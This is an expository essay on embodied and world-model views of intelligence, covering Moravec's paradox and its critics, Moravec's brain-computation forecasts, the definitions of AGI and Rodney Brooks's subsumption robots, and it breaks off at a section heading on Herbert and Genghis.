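# Embodied and world-model views of intelligence, Moravec's paradox and AI timelines

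## What is claimed about bodies, world models and AI forecasts

The embodied view in artificial intelligence (AI) is that intelligence depends on a body that senses and acts, or at least on learning from the kind of data such a body collects. Its supporters predict that the systems behind today's chatbots will stall short of human intelligence because they learned mainly from text and so lack a foundation that people and animals have. Opponents reply that reasoning can keep improving without a body. Which side is right matters for predicting when very capable AI will arrive and what it will be able to do at that point.

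Both sides can cite events of 2026 as evidence. On 20 November the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he found it working with Claude, the language model of his employer, Anthropic. Volunteers ran the 17 million lines of machine-readable proof through several independent checking programs and certified it the next day in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In April Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to found the company AMI Labs, had asked in the slides for a lecture at Brown University, *World Models* (2026), why AI can write code and pass the bar exam but cannot clear the dinner table. Nam's *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) quotes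 him in Seoul in October saying that no robot can do what a 10-year-old does without training. The November proof does not contradict him, because his complaint concerns abilities that proving theorems does not require. He had already granted that AI can prove theorems, as Jo's *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (2026) reports.

### Language models, timelines and AGI

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, which is roughly a very large formula whose numerical settings a computer tunes on examples. Engineers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a run of tokens and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the settings to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over most of the text on the public internet. LeCun puts a typical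 training set at 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person reading nine hours a day about 400,000 years to read. To write, the network picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats.

This is only the first stage of training. Developers usually go on to train the network on images and code, and by reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem with a checkable answer, and training strengthens whatever led to success. So "trained on text" is now a simplification. In an interview reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), LeCun said that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. Taken literally, that claim applies to a kind of system that the leading developers have mostly stopped building. In Seoul, by Jo's account, he made a broader objection that does apply to current systems.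 He said that LLMs capture the knowledge in text, images and video well enough but still lack a reliable understanding of cause and effect in the physical world.

An AI timeline is a forecast of when some stated level of AI will exist. The best form gives a probability for each date, such as 20 per cent by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2040 (invented figures). An estimate like "around 2040" gives only one point of that timeline. Both kinds of forecast are only as clear as their definition of the level of AI they predict.

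AI forecasts are usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. Researchers disagree about whether that range includes manual work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) deliberately excludes it, defining AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its 100-point scale gives ten points to each of ten broad abilities taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence. Motor skill and touch earn no points because the aim is to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. Vision does count, and GPT-5 scored 4 out of 10 on it, compared with 10 out of 10 in mathematics. Its lowest score was zero, for storing new long-term memories, a weakness with no obvious connection to lacking a body.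 The definition also leaves out acting on one's own initiative, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes it for not stating whether answering when prompted is enough.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, collects several other definitions. They differ in how much physical ability they require. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asks for a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", which seems not to require walking. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed the Coffee Test, in which a machine enters an unfamiliar kitchen and makes a cup of coffee. OpenAI's definition, systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", falls between the two. Whether a machine without hands could meet it depends on how much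 economic value comes from desk work and how one measures that value.

Goldfeder and colleagues also separate definitions based on what a system can do out of the box from those based on what it can learn to do. The difference matters a good deal for robots. A household robot that needed twenty hours of practice in each new home would fail by the first standard but might pass by the second, which is also the standard people apply to a teenager learning to drive.

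Transformative AI is a looser term for any AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Because the definition is based on effects, it doesn't directly require a body. An AI without one could qualify by speeding up science enough, but someone who thinks such a change has to include factories, farms and building sites will in practice require robots.

Adding a physical requirement to the definition of AGI can only move a forecast later or leave it unchanged. Let $C$ be the event that AI matches people at cognitive tasks by some date, and $R$ the event that it matches them at physical tasks by the same date. Then $P(C \text{ and } R) \le P(C)$. If a forecaster gives 60 per cent to $C$ and 30 per cent to $R$, the chance of AGI by that date is at most 30 per cent when the definition requires both. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the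 coming decade and still publish different dates for "AGI", because only one of them counts physical tasks.

### Necessity, definition and bottleneck

Much of the argument about bodies runs together three claims that need separate evidence:

- Necessity: intelligence cannot arise without sensorimotor experience, that is, experience of sensing and moving.
- Definition: physical competence is part of what general intelligence means, so a system that lacks it is not generally intelligent, whatever else it can do.
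- Bottleneck: physical competence will arrive later than intellectual competence, and will hold back AI's effects until it does.

The necessity claim is about how minds come about, and a counterexample could refute it. People adopt a definition because it is useful for some purpose, so no experiment could refute it, and one can ask only that they use it consistently. The bottleneck claim is a forecast about engineering and economics.

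A person can hold any one of these claims and deny the other two. For example, a researcher might think that no program will grasp cause and effect until it has learned from sensory data, but still be willing to call the finished program generally intelligent if it ran in a data centre and had no body. She accepts the necessity claim and rejects the definition claim. She also has a reason to reject the bottleneck claim, because if broad intelligence grows out of sensorimotor learning, capable robots should appear before it or along with it. This seems to deserve more attention than it gets, since people often assert the necessity and bottleneck claims together. The two are consistent only if the AI that arrives before capable robots falls short of general intelligence.

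Someone who accepts the Coffee Test as the mark of AGI can still deny that embodiment is necessary for intelligence. They may well believe that a model trained on text will pass the test by writing the control software for a robot arm it has never used. They may also expect AI's impact to come through research and office work, in which case failing the test would delay the label "AGI" but little else.

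Someone can also hold the bottleneck claim without the others. An economist could accept the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, expect a language model to score 100 on it, and still predict that growth will be held back until robots can lay bricks and run laboratories. This prediction is consistent with the definition, since Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation.

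LeCun mainly makes a fairly mild version of the necessity claim. He calls for sensory data but does not insist on a body. V-JEPA 2, one of the systems he presents in his lecture, learned from a million hours of recorded video without acting. On definition, he says that the phrase "artificial general intelligence" makes no sense because human intelligence is itself highly specialised, and he describes intelligence as the ability to accomplish new tasks with little or no training. His paper with Goldfeder and colleagues objects that Hassabis's wording appears to exclude physical tasks like locomotion. This comes close to the definition claim, but the paper proposes dropping the word "general" and aiming for systems that adapt quickly.

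The Riemann proof is relevant only to the claim about necessity. Research mathematics by a language model is very strong evidence against the claim that no serious reasoning of any kind can develop without a body. A defender can instead make the narrower claim that the whole breadth of human intelligence needs sensory learning, even though some parts of it do not. This is more defensible, and it fits LeCun's own wording ("human-level AI"). But each new success in mathematics or programming is then weaker evidence against the claim, so its defenders should say which abilities a text-trained system will fail to acquire.

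The three claims also affect timelines differently. If the necessity claim is true, progress in language models is little evidence of when AGI will arrive, because AGI requires another method. The definition claim changes only the date at which AI would count as "AGI". The bottleneck claim delays the economic consequences of intellectual AGI but not its arrival.

### What people mean by a world model

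The proposed remedy for a missing physical foundation is usually a "world model", another ambiguous term. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded the company World Labs, calls it "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today" in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). People use it in at least three ways.

In the strict sense a world model is a predictor conditioned on actions: given the present situation and something the system might do, it predicts what would follow. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, write the narrow version as a learned transition function

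$$\hat{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the environment at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and the function gives the probability of each possible next state $s_{t+1}$. Researchers in reinforcement learning pair it with a second function that predicts the reward. A robot rarely sees the full state, since a cup may have a crack on its far side, so in practice the model has to estimate $s_t$ from the history of what the robot has observed and done. Suppose the cup stands near the edge of a table. The robot can ask the model what happens if it pushes left, what happens if it pushes right, and what happens if it grips the handle, and then do whichever has the best predicted result. That is planning, and it is the reason LeCun wants such models. He adds a condition of his own, that the prediction should be of an abstract summary of the scene and should skip details that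 nobody could predict.

Others use the term "world model" for video generators. When OpenAI released its video generator Sora as a form of world simulation, it set off a debate about whether such systems are world models, according to Zidan and colleagues. The argument that they are is that realistic video requires some knowledge of how objects move and how light falls, and Li's description of a world model, as a model of "the statistical structure of space and time", is broad enough to include them. LeCun disagrees, and lists video generation systems among the things that world models should not be. A program that continues a clip predicts what is likely to appear next, which by itself is not enough for a robot to work out what would happen if it pushed left instead of right. The distinction is less clear for generators that accept commands, such as Google DeepMind's interactive system Genie.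 LeCun's remaining objection to these is that they devote their effort to every visible detail.

The phrase "world model" can also refer to something that a network trained on text has learned. Suppose a network is trained only on written lists of moves from a board game. Keeping track of which squares are occupied would help it predict the next legal move, and researchers can test whether it does so by trying to read the position of the pieces from its internal numbers. If that works, people say that the network "has a world model", although nobody designed one or showed the network a board. A world model in this sense need not involve pictures or any action by the network.

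So one researcher can say that language models have world models, another can deny it, and both can be right if they use the term differently. The survey by Zidan and colleagues uses it both ways. It includes "world knowledge in LLMs" in its timeline of world-modelling milestones, but elsewhere describes LLMs as generally lacking persistent representations of the state of the world. Below, "world model" without qualification means the strict, action-conditioned kind.

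### The main positions

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it is easier to make machines match adults at chess or intelligence tests than to make them match infants at seeing and moving. Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded that engineers should start with machines that act in the real world and build intelligence up from there, with as little internal modelling as possible. LeCun agrees that the physical world is important but wants an internal model at the centre, and he considers LLMs useful products that will not lead to real intelligence, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. Li says language models lack a grasp of space and of how objects in it respond to force. Martial Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, treats world models chiefly as a faster and cheaper way to get capable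 robots, according to ABC News' report.

On the other side, Hendrycks and his co-authors treat general intelligence as cognitive and measurable without testing motor skills. Hassabis argues that the human brain is extremely general and can in principle learn anything computable, and he judges AGI by cognitive tasks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made the strongest and earliest of these claims in 2023 when, according to Goldfeder and colleagues, they said that AGI had already arrived.

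## Moravec's paradox, its explanation and its critics

Moravec stated his paradox in the book *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to bring computers to an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes the passage in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay that disputes it.

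The remark came out of about twenty years of frustration with robots. By 1965, as Moravec recalls in *The Universal Robot*, computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, research groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to the same sort of computer. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec worked, later built two desk-sized computers that played chess among the world's top 100 players, as long as someone typed in the moves. Finding and moving the pieces would have taken a complicated and unreliable robot. Moravec roughly estimated that the average computer of the time was a million times better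 than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving in the real world.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had drawn a similar lesson from a robot. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), he describes a machine that he and Seymour Papert built at MIT in the late 1960s to stack children's blocks. It needed hundreds of small programs to find the edges of blocks, recognise its own hand, check the camera's readings by touch and confirm that each planned step had happened. Even a rule against taking blocks from the tower to finish building it was hard to supply in a general form. Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". He added that people notice simple mental processes that work badly more than complex ones that work well, so they cannot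 trust their offhand sense of which skills are simple.

Minsky's claim is weaker than Moravec's. If Minsky is right, the feeling of ease is poor evidence that a task needs little machinery. But effortful tasks could also need a great deal of machinery, so it doesn't follow that they are easy for machines.

### The evolutionary explanation

Moravec explained the pattern by the age of the skills. His argument runs roughly as follows:

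1. Natural selection gradually improves any skill that helps animals survive and reproduce.
2. It has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the human brain are efficiently organised for them.
3. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so selection has had little time to improve it.
4. People are therefore superb at perception and movement and, in an absolute sense, poor at reasoning.
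5. They don't notice this, because everyone can see and walk, and until recently no other creature or machine could reason better than they did.
6. A machine that has to match people therefore faces a very high standard in perception and a low one in reasoning.

Arithmetic is the clearest case of step 4. Moravec (2000) writes in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that longhand calculation uses tens of billions of neurons from the vision and motor systems to process about one digit a second. He adds that if a surgeon could rewire the brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would do a trillion calculations a second, a million times more than the early computers. Those computers outperformed people at arithmetic because people use their enormous brains very inefficiently for it.

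In *Mind Children* Moravec also called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", effective only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. This is in some tension with the claim that reasoning is easy for machines, because it implies that a machine without such knowledge should reason badly outside a narrow domain. Moravec accepted this, and gave the example of a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it has no model of people, diseases or bicycles. So he held that narrow reasoning is easy but broad reasoning needs a sensorimotor foundation, which is close to the milder form of the necessity claim. Brooks used the same evolutionary timescale to argue that engineers should build that foundation first. People who cite the paradox often leave out the need for a foundation and take the paradox to mean that reasoning in general is easy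 for machines.

### From the retina to a date

Moravec also tried to work out how much computing a machine would need to match the whole brain, including the old and well-optimised parts. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision researchers had already written programs that do a similar job. The retina reports on about a million patches of the image, marking edges and motion, and does so about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each such detection. So the retina is worth

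$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9$$

instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). He takes the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large. Multiplying gives 100 million MIPS, or $10^{14}$ instructions per second, for "overall human behavior".

The dimensions in the paper don't quite produce that ratio. A retina one centimetre square and half a millimetre thick has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, and 1,500 cubic centimetres is about 30,000 times that. To get 100,000, the retina must cover only about a third of a square centimetre, which fits his wording ("less than a centimeter square"), though he doesn't give that figure. Two years later he described a patch two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick. He scaled up by weight, again arrived at almost 100 million MIPS, and called the step "a risky extrapolation". The factor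 of three matters little here, because it moves the date by less than two years when computing power doubles every year.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position. That made Deep Blue equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because Moravec had no independent measurement of that fraction and could as easily have called a tenth or a hundredth plausible.

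The journal published objections alongside the paper. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that Moravec's examples of progress (chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting) came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed limited by computing speed. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, where faster machines might not help. Moravec answered that human intuition is mostly unconscious and requires "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", but he still treated computing power as what set the pace of progress. In the same exchange, Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina, a flat and highly optimised tissue, is typical of the brain. He estimated the brain's computing power at 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure, by counting signals between columns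 of cells in the cortex. Moravec agreed that the retina is untypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computational equivalent for one. If computing power keeps doubling every year, even a hundredfold underestimate would delay his forecast by less than seven years.

To estimate a date, Moravec asked when 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000, since a machine that does a person's work makes economic sense only if it is cheaper than the person. The computers running individual AI programs had reached 500 MIPS by 1998. Reaching 100 million would take between 17 and 18 more doublings, ending around 2016 if computing power doubled every year, 2024 if it doubled every eighteen months and 2033 if it doubled every two years. Moravec's answer was the 2020s, with the hardware in home computers "before 2030", so he was allowing for somewhat slower growth than the annual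 doubling he saw at the time.

His estimates had changed over the years, as Moravec (2004) recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution*:

| Estimate | Operations per second | Method | When the hardware would exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | $10^{12}$ | Switching operations in the brain and in circuits | About ten years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | $10^{13}$ | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
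| 1998 | $10^{14}$ | Retina, scaled by volume | About 2030, for $1,000 |

Between Moravec's second and third estimates, the computing requirement rose tenfold and the acceptable price fell tenfold. The predicted date hardly moved, though, because computing had become cheaper faster than he expected.

Moravec did not think human-level AI was far away. The 1998 paper compares human abilities to a landscape and computing to a rising flood. Arithmetic is in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the peaks. He expected the flood to cover the peaks within half a century, by about 2048. *The Universal Robot* predicts simple robots in 2000–2010, robots that learn from reward and punishment in 2010–2020, robots that rehearse their actions in a simulation of their surroundings (a world model in the strict sense)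 in 2020–2030, and robots that reason in 2030–2040.

People still dispute exactly what Moravec predicted. Yudkowsky (2021), in the essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attributes to him a forecast of AGI around 2010. In the comments, Paul Christiano called this a misreading and quoted a passage about hardware from *Mind Children*. In it, Moravec expected a supercomputer costing $10 million to be powerful enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 to be as powerful by 2030. Another comment quotes the book's description of robots fifty years later, whose reasoning should be "astonishingly better than a human's" and whose perceptual and motor abilities would "probably be comparable to ours". That forecast is for about 2038, and it keeps reasoning ahead of perception and movement, as in the paradox, but with only a small gap between them.

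Yudkowsky's more important objection is to the method. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would infer that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Machines use energy quite differently from brains, and he argues that they will use computation just as differently, so the date when computers match the brain's computation doesn't tell us when AGI will arrive. This seems right as an objection to predicting an arrival date from hardware trends, but it is a weaker objection to the idea that computing is a major constraint, which has independent support. Carl Shulman replied in the comments that growth in computing explains more of AI's historical progress than growth in research labour does.

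### Erdil's version

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, tried to improve the evolutionary explanation. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) argues that how hard a skill is for machines depends on how strongly evolution selected for it, as well as on its age. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information with one another far faster than people do. Erdil's explanation is that selection for communication was weak until human culture began to develop rapidly, because an animal gains little from communicating well when the rest of its species communicates badly.

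Erdil also disputes Moravec's claim that a billion years of experience is "encoded" in the brain's sensory and motor regions, arguing that the genome is too small to hold it. He estimates that the brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take 100 terabytes to store at one byte each, while the genome holds roughly 400 megabytes. Genes can therefore specify the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some instincts, but the strengths of individual connections have to be learned within a lifetime. On this account, evolution has given people very good methods for learning to see and move, and engineers have to match those methods.

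Next Erdil compares the brain with current AI systems on computing, data and algorithms. He puts the brain at $10^{14}$ to $10^{16}$ operations per second, which places Moravec's 1998 figure at the bottom of his range. One H100, an Nvidia processor launched in 2022, has similar raw power, though it costs far more than $1,000. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a person's learning up to that age takes $10^{23}$ to $10^{25}$ operations. Leading AI systems already use at least that much computing and far more data. He infers that where people still do better, they must have better algorithms, and that this is most likely for skills that are both old and valuable for survival.

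He therefore asks how long selection has worked on a task, how much doing it better helped an animal leave offspring, and whether developers can collect much more training data for it than a person meets in a lifetime. He suggests the gap between the best people and the median person after equal training as a rough proxy for the first two, because strong selection tends to remove such differences. Nearly everyone has good muscle control, while the best mathematicians may be ten times as productive as ordinary ones. A wide gap suggests that AI will automate the task sooner. Such gaps also explain the illusion in the paradox, since people call a task hard when some are much better at it than others.

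Based on these criteria, Erdil expected AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science relatively early, along with software engineering, writing novels, composing, and the parts of senior management that people can do remotely. He expected it to take over the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later. Teachers and pharmacists usually work in person too, but they do not have the same protection because their jobs need little dexterity. He called these predictions speculative. The criteria give only the order of tasks, not the dates when AI will take them over.

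### Narayanan's objections

Narayanan first objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A researcher could test it by measuring how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plotting one against the other. If the paradox held, the plot would slope downward. But researchers who say it holds are thinking of tasks that interest researchers, and he argues that this selection alone could produce the slope.

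Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines (invented figures). How hard a task is for people is then unrelated to how hard it is for machines. Suppose we drop the 100 that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing noughts and crosses, because programmers solve these easily. We also drop the 100 that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or hit songs, because serious researchers mostly avoid them. Among the remaining 200, every task that is easy for people is hard for machines and vice versa, so Moravec's paradox appears to hold perfectly even though the original 400 tasks showed no such relationship.

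Allen Newell, another founder of AI, had made a related complaint before *Mind Children* came out, calling it a "myth" that higher reasoning is easy to automate and recognition hard (Newell, 1983). He traced this myth to a split between two research communities, each of which took up the tasks that suited its tools. Engineers who thought in terms of continuous quantities worked on recognising patterns, while researchers who wrote symbolic programs worked on games, puzzles and proofs.

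Selection of this kind is a good reason to doubt any general law, but it is less convincing against the original observation. Minsky's group expected stacking blocks to be manageable, rather than choosing it because it was hard, and found "an unexpected universe of complications". Moravec compared programs that ran on similar computers in the same few laboratories, and the difference between them was enormous. The observation was true of AI from about 1970 to 2000, even if nobody could say how far it extended.

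Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. The successes that impressed Moravec were symbolic programs such as STRIPS, a planner from around 1970 that worked out how to rearrange blocks. Such programs succeed in closed domains with fully specified rules but quickly fail outside them. Open-ended reasoning takes common sense, which believers in the paradox class as easy for people and hard for machines. Abstract reasoning may therefore not be a separate skill that a machine can acquire without the older abilities beneath it. Narayanan suggests that AI's limits may instead depend on whether its answers can be checked quickly and whether the necessary knowledge exists. A chess program can get an accurate result for each of millions of games, but nobody can judge millions of legal arguments that accurately.

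Finally, he argues that the paradox fails as a predictor and does harm when people rely on it. It encourages some people to expect superhuman AI scientists and chief executives soon, because reasoning is supposedly easy for AI, and others to assume that robots can't improve suddenly. He would rather societies prepare for technologies that already exist, which usually take years to spread.

### Six cases

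Arithmetic and chess fit every account of the paradox, because people do both awkwardly, both are recent in evolutionary terms, and both have complete rules and answers that a machine can check. But Moravec drew the pattern from these same examples, so they can hardly confirm it.

Image recognition is the most difficult case for the evolutionary explanation. Vision is about as old and as useful as any animal skill, and nearly everyone is good at it. Language is far younger, yet machines improved dramatically at recognising objects around 2012 and 2013, years before they could hold a fluent conversation. Narayanan reasonably emphasises this, and it counts against ranking tasks by their evolutionary age. He also notes that the main ideas behind the advance dated from the 1980s and that it had to wait for researchers to use graphics processors. That delay supports Moravec's other view, that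 machine perception was limited by computing power. In 1998 he had set out a scale from 1 MIPS for following a white line to 10,000 MIPS for finding objects in clutter, and had said that learning would matter more as computers grew more powerful. Erdil can explain the early progress in image recognition through plentiful data, but then the evolutionary factors add little to the explanation.

Another weakness of the evolutionary explanation is that it is unclear how to date a task, as walking and folding laundry show. Animals have walked on legs for hundreds of millions of years. Clothes are recent, but Moravec and Erdil would count folding them as old because it relies on hands and eyes, which are old. By the same reasoning, bookkeeping should be old too, since Moravec (2000) says in *Ripples and Puddles* that clerks recognise written symbols as their ancestors identified berries, and handle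 pencils as those ancestors handled hunting sticks. Unless the rule for dating tasks is fixed in advance, the theory can fit almost any result. Progress on both walking and laundry folding was slow, as the paradox predicts, but legged robots now walk competently over ordinary ground, while dependable laundry folding in an unfamiliar home is still a goal. The age of the abilities involved does not explain that difference. A likelier explanation is that robots can practise walking endlessly in a simulator, while cloth is harder to simulate.

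Erdil's predictions about mathematical research were more accurate than Narayanan's. In December 2024 Erdil listed its abstract parts among the earlier tasks that AI would automate. Less than two years later Alpöge, working with Claude, produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that volunteers from the Lean community certified. Months before the proof, Narayanan had written that AI able to replace human expertise in open-ended fields such as scientific research was "still very much unsolved". His emphasis on checking still holds up fairly well, though. A program can verify a formal proof line by line, so his own account would predict faster progress in mathematics than in other parts of science.

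The history of machine proof also supports Moravec less than the Riemann result might suggest. He ranked theorem proving as relatively easy for machines partly because in 1996 a program called EQP, after five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, had proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. AI took another thirty years, and vastly more computing, to help prove a conjecture as famous as the Riemann hypothesis, and it managed image recognition, translation and conversation first. Even if research mathematics was easy in an absolute sense, machines did not do it early. The systems that succeeded were also not developed in the way Moravec favoured. In *Ripples and Puddles* he expected work on perception and robots to contribute most to reaching human-level machines, and doubted that reasoning programs would ever acquire broad verbal common sense. However, he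 was thinking of programs with hand-written rules, and did not consider one that would learn common sense from most of the text on the internet.

### What a fair test would sample

A fair test of the paradox would need tasks chosen before anyone looked at how well machines do them. One reasonable source is a random sample of the duties that labour statisticians list for each occupation, with household chores added. This would include dull tasks that spreadsheets handled decades ago and tasks that nobody can do well, both of which discussions of the paradox leave out. For a forecast of economic effects, it would make sense to weight each task by the wages people earn doing it. A claim about intelligence in general would need a different weighting, and it is not clear what that should be.

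The measure of human difficulty shouldn't depend on how effortful a task feels, since Minsky's point is that this feeling misleads. One could use the hours of training people need to reach a fixed standard, or Erdil's gap between the best people and the median. For machines, one could record the year a system first met the same standard, along with the money, data and computing that developers had devoted to the task, because otherwise a neglected task would look like a hard one. The sample must include tasks that no machine can yet do, marked as unsolved at the date of the test. Leaving them out would remove many tasks that are hard for both people and machines, which is half of the mistake Narayanan describes.

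The evolutionary explanation needs a further test, in which judges who don't know the machine results estimate how old each skill is and how strongly selection has acted on it. Researchers would then check whether those estimates improve a prediction that already uses the amount of training data and the ease of checking an answer. If they don't, the explanation may still be true of brains, but it wouldn't improve forecasts.

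## Rodney Brooks and intelligence built from acting in the world

Brooks treated the evolutionary argument as advice to engineers, and in late 1984 he started building complete robots at MIT that had to work in ordinary rooms from the beginning. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) bases this work on his physical grounding hypothesis, a strong version of the necessity claim. It holds that a system can be intelligent only if its representations are grounded in the physical world, so its builders have to connect it to that world through sensors and motors. Brooks wrote that typed input and output "are no longer of interest".

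He also claimed, more surprisingly, that a robot connected to the world in this way hardly needs an internal model of it. In *Intelligence without Representation*, which he finished in 1987 and published in 1991, he argued that a machine can behave intelligently without explicit internal representations for a program to manipulate. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) argues that it can also do so without explicit reasoning.

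### Robots that planned inside a model

Brooks was reacting against robots like Shakey at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s, Moravec's Cart at Stanford, and Hilare in Toulouse. Each sensed its surroundings, built a two- or three-dimensional model of them, used the model to make a plan, and then carried out the plan. Brooks calls this the sense-model-plan-act framework.

The approach worked, but very slowly, and only in places where almost nothing moved and which the researchers had partly arranged to suit the robot. The robots used the most powerful computers their laboratories had, but perception and modelling took up most of the computing time. Shakey's experimenters sometimes had a "gremlin" secretly move a block, though usually only once in a run of many hours. Shakey might discover the change later if it affected the current task. Around the Cart, only shadows moved, as the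 sun crossed the sky, and they were enough to upset its estimate of its own position. The researchers seem to have assumed that they could solve the static case before moving on to a changing world, but nobody ever extended these robots to handle one.

Brooks's best example comes from engineers who weren't trying to prove him right. In the early 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA paid for a vehicle that would use cameras to follow a paved road in daylight. The first programs were meant to build a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and plan a path along it, but they couldn't recover an accurate model from the images, and some of the roads they produced were absurd. Under pressure to demonstrate a working vehicle, teams at Martin Marietta and Carnegie Mellon gave up the model. Their new programs picked out the road in the camera image and steered to stay on it, and both succeeded.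 So a robot can sometimes do without a model of the world, at least when everything it needs to know is in view.

### The subsumption architecture

Brooks's alternative, the subsumption architecture, divides a robot's control system by behaviour. In a conventional robot, separate modules handle perception, modelling and planning, and none can do anything useful alone. In Brooks's robots, each layer connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles. Engineers debug the first layer in the real world, then leave it running and add the next.

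A layer consists of small units called finite state machines. Each unit is in one of a few states, and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. The messages are small numbers, and there is no central memory or controller. Because all the layers run at the same time, they can issue conflicting commands. A higher layer resolves the conflict by tapping into a lower layer's wiring. It can inhibit a wire, which blocks any message on it, or suppress it, which blocks the message and substitutes one from the higher layer. In most of the robots the block lasts about 0.08 seconds, so the lower layer takes over again almost immediately unless the higher layer keeps sending messages.

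Allen, the first of these robots, had three layers: avoid, wander and explore. The avoid layer treats every sonar echo as a push away from whatever returned it, and the push weakens with the square of the distance. If the echoes come from distances $d_i$ in directions $\mathbf{u}_i$, the total push is

$$\mathbf{F} = -k\sum_i \frac{\mathbf{u}_i}{d_i^2},$$

where $k$ sets the strength. The robot moves in the direction of $\mathbf{F}$ if the push is large enough. A separate reflex halts it when it is moving forward and something is right in front. With this layer alone, Allen sat in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then scurried away.

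The wander layer picks a random heading about every ten seconds and adds it to the push. The sum suppresses the avoid layer's own command, but Allen still keeps clear of things because the sum includes the push. The explore layer uses the sonar to find distant places and suppresses wander's random heading with a heading towards one of them. The push still keeps Allen from following this heading exactly, so the explore layer tracks the robot's actual movement from how far the wheels have turned and sends corrections.

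Suppose Allen is heading north across an office when someone stops ahead of it, 45 degrees to the right. Let the explore layer's heading have strength 1 and the push away from the person have strength $0.5/d^2$ at $d$ metres (invented figures). Allen moves in the direction of the sum of these two vectors. When the person is 2 metres away, the push is 0.125 and Allen turns about 6 degrees to the left. At 1 metre, the push is 0.5 and the turn is about 29 degrees. If the person steps directly in front, the halt reflex stops Allen from moving forward, but Allen can still turn. Once the person leaves, the push disappears and the explore layer corrects for the detour. Allen has avoided the person without forming any description of a person or planning a route.

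The same arithmetic suggests that the method will fail in a dead end, where the push from the walls can cancel the pull towards the goal. None of these three layers represents the way out.

### Herbert and Genghis

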